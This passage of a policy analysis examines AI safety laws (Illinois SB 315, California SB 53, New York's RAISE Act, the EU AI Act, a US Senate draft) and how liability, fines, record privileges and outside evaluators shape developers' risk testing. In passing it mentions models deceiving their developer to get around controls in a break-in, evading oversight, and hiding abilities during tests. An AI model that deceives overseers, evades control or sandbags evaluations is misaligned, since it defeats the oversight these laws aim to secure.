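SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use. The act contains neither SB 3444's shield nor SB 3261's ban on unreasonably risky releases. It gives victims no new right to sue but preserves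 their existing rights. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so a victim might still be able to cite a violation as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit.

The two companies probably gave up little with their endorsements. According to SB 3261's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 315 lets each company write its own framework.

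### What the reporting laws make developers look for

Illinois largely copied its definitions and thresholds from California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The table compares these laws with the EU AI Act and a proposal under discussion in the US Senate.

| Rule | What the developer must assess | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, using thresholds it sets itself | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
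| New York's amended RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, in force for new models since August 2025 | Systemic risks, using state-of-the-art evaluations | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
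| Senate draft, as reported in September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, under a duty of care | The government could demand proof of precautions and block a release |

The state laws would give the hospital's patients little protection. Under the Illinois definition, which follows California's, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without studying how much its model helps a human hacker. It must consider whether an agent could attack the hospital by itself, but only if the harm could exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

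The laws also let developers decide how dangerous a capability must be before they act. A company could set a high threshold, promise modest tests, run them and learn very little. The Illinois auditors would probably not object, because they check compliance with the act and the company's own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly describes the audits as confirming that companies follow "their own standards."

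New York also retreated from stronger rules. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with the wording of SB 53 (Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*), and the amended act does not include the prohibition. The NYU center says New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

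Incident reports have a different weakness, because the deadline depends on what the developer has learned. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company that rarely checks its logs will rarely trigger the deadline. The law also covers few kinds of incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have counted under that category. It might have counted under another if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. SB 3261 would have covered any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt.

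The state laws still help fix an intent-based standard. A developer that promised to test for a capability but didn't has broken the law regardless of what it knew, and one that did test has a record of what it found. The laws help less with an effects-based standard, because developers that must test can't avoid having records, and those records are still just as useful to plaintiffs.

### Europe asks for good tests, and the Senate for reasonable steps

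Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do serious damage across the Union. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

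The phrase "state of the art" rules out testing only with weak methods. In July 2025 the European Commission published a more detailed, voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Under the code, developers should draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and guard against models that hide their abilities during a test. The code's list of risks includes help with large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not a human directs them.

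The fines apply to a developer that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently," so a developer that did not know it was breaking them can still be fined if a reasonable company would have known. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026, but does not appear to have done so yet. Under the new product liability directive, skipping a required evaluation could also lead a court to presume that the model was defective.

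European rules can also let developers stay unaware of some risks. The code normally calls for independent external evaluators, but a developer does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Commission can order its own evaluation of a model, which makes misusing these exceptions riskier.

US Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require the most advanced AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including those of California,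 New York and Illinois. The senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

No text was public when the reports appeared in September, and the wording of the duty could matter a great deal. If it covered only known risks, a developer could satisfy it by learning little about its model's risks. If it covered risks that a reasonable developer would discover, it would work like negligence but would apply before an accident happened. Cruz has spoken mainly of biological and nuclear threats, so cyberattacks on hospitals might not be covered. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. That would make it harder to pass off weak tests as good ones, but only for the dangers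 the experts chose to look for.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Fines need not be enormous to change a developer's decision, but the amount needed depends heavily on the liability standard. In the earlier example of a $3 million test, a developer under an actual-knowledge standard saves $7 million by not testing. The largest Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, so even a developer certain to pay it would save money by skipping the test.

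Under strict liability, a company saves much less by not testing. When test records help victims as much as they did in that example, it saves only $0.8 million, so a $1 million fine is enough to make testing worthwhile if the chance of paying it is above 80%. Under the EU's rule, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million, and a 2.5% chance of paying that would make the test worthwhile even under a knowledge standard.

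These figures leave out bad publicity and the possibility of several violations at once, both of which would make the state fines more effective. They also assume that the law requires testing. A fine for breaking a framework gives no incentive to run a test that the framework does not require.

The example also shows how large Ramakrishnan's extra damages for failing to investigate would have to be. Suppose a court increases an untested developer's damages by a fraction *s*. If *q* is again the probability that victims can prove their case, the developer expects to pay 20*q*(1 + *s*) million dollars. Under strict liability, a developer that tests expects to pay 8.8 million, so testing becomes cheaper when

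*s* > 0.44/*q* − 1.

The surcharge must be just over 10% if *q* is 0.4, about 30% if *q* is 0.34, as in the earlier misuse case, and more than 120% if *q* is 0.2. It has to be largest where victims are least likely to win, but a jury may hesitate to impose a large penalty when the evidence is weak.

Extra damages of this kind cannot fix a standard based on actual knowledge. A developer that doesn't test its model isn't liable under that standard, so the court has no damages to increase. A legislature would need to directly penalize the failure to investigate, as the EU does.

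The same surcharge could apply to a developer that refuses to use independent evaluators. A related proposal by Ramakrishnan would impose extra damages when a developer omits a precaution that a comparable company used. It would apply here once one leading developer had given independent evaluators access. Under either proposal, a company might hire a friendly evaluator for a week and claim to have taken a reasonable step.

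### Keeping candid records out of court

The law can also leave testing voluntary but reduce the legal risk for developers who do it. American hospitals and airlines have had this kind of protection for decades.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialized organization that studies such reports. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. They can still get the patient's medical records and question the doctors, because the act protects only the material prepared for the reporting system. A court can allow the analysis to be used in a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

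Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration will not fine a pilot or suspend a license over a reported violation if the pilot filed within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no recent violations. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports, which suggests that people are willing to describe their mistakes when the penalty for doing so is low. But the number of reports does not show how many accidents they have prevented, and the system protects pilots from the regulator, not from lawsuits by injured passengers.

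A separate rule keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of suits for damages. Victims' families can use the board's factual evidence but must make their own case about who was at fault.

The $3 million test example shows what a similar rule might do for AI. Suppose protecting the records lowers victims' chance of proving a case against a developer that tested from 90% to 40%, which is also their chance against a developer that did not test. Under strict liability, testing would then cost the developer $7.8 million instead of $8.8 million. The developer would run the test, because that is slightly less than the $8 million it expects to pay without testing.

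Victims as a group gain from this. The test cuts the expected harm from $20 million to $2 million and the amount they recover from $8 million to $0.8 million, so their uncompensated loss falls from $12 million to $1.2 million. But the people who are still injured recover less than they would with access to the records, and they may find it hard to accept that the law has hidden the best evidence for the sake of others.

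Protecting test records is a bad bargain if the developer would have tested anyway. If *q* is 0.5, strict liability already makes testing cheaper than not testing, so protecting the records only cuts what victims recover from $1.8 million to $1 million. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992). An injured sailor asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the company claimed a privilege for candid self-criticism. The court rejected the claim, partly because the risk of being sued over unsafe conditions already gives companies a strong reason to carry out routine safety reviews.

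Letting developers withhold test records from court would make an intent-based standard worse. A developer that never tests would still avoid liability, so it would have no new reason to start testing. A developer that tested, found a danger and ignored it would be much harder to hold liable, because the records prove what it knew. Under a negligence standard, careful developers want to show their records to the jury, so a fair rule would have to stop them from revealing good results while withholding bad ones.

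The hospital rule's distinction between facts and analysis would also be hard to copy. Doctors need a medical record to treat the patient, so the record exists for plaintiffs to use even if the later analysis is protected. For a model, the test result is usually both the fact and the damaging evidence. A legislature could protect the staff's discussion of the results but not the scores. That might encourage employees to speak frankly, but it would do little for a developer worried about the scores.

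In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal act did not protect medical-error reports that state law already required hospitals to make. By the same reasoning, a privilege for voluntary safety work might not cover the assessments that California and Illinois expect from developers. SB 315 exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests. This keeps them from journalists and competitors, but does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copies in a lawsuit.

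### Letting outsiders look

Because liability law alone may not make developers look for risks, Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate them properly. So far, the leading developers have mostly chosen which outsiders test their models.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

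In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Delaying a report's publication affects the public more than the developer's liability. Once METR tells OpenAI's staff that a model can take over a hospital's network, the company has actual knowledge, even if the report comes out months later. But customers and regulators may learn of the danger only after the model is released, and other developers lose a warning that could have led them to test their own models. A redaction can have a longer effect. If the company removes the passage describing the capability, the patients' lawyers may not know to ask for it, although they could still demand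 the original from OpenAI or METR.

Outside evaluators can help under both intent-based and effects-based standards. Under an intent-based standard, they make it harder for a company to remain ignorant of its model's risks, because the company does not fully control what they find or whom they tell. Under negligence, hiring them is good evidence of care. They help least under strict liability, where care is no defense and an independent report may be the plaintiff's most convincing evidence.

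A developer that wanted to learn little could agree to a narrow scope of testing, let the evaluators see only a model with its safeguards on, or give them too little time. These agreements are voluntary, so the developer could also end one after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away.

The Illinois audits are compulsory, and SB 315 prohibits an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can pick another the next year. It can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The act entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need to check compliance, but does not clearly entitle them to test a model themselves.

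A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Because the evaluators would have to examine the model itself, a developer could not comply just by following an undemanding framework. The value of the assessments would still depend on who chose the evaluators and who decided which tests they could run.

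In California, Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed voluntary review panels to test AI programs. An article reproduced on the California State Senate's *In The News* page also quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, who thinks the industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shields developers from most liability. Combining the two ideas would improve on SB 3444 if the protection depended on what the panel found and how the developer responded. Developers would then have to let competent reviewers look for dangers before they could be excused for harm. But if the shield covered negligence, victims would still bear the losses from anything the panel missed.
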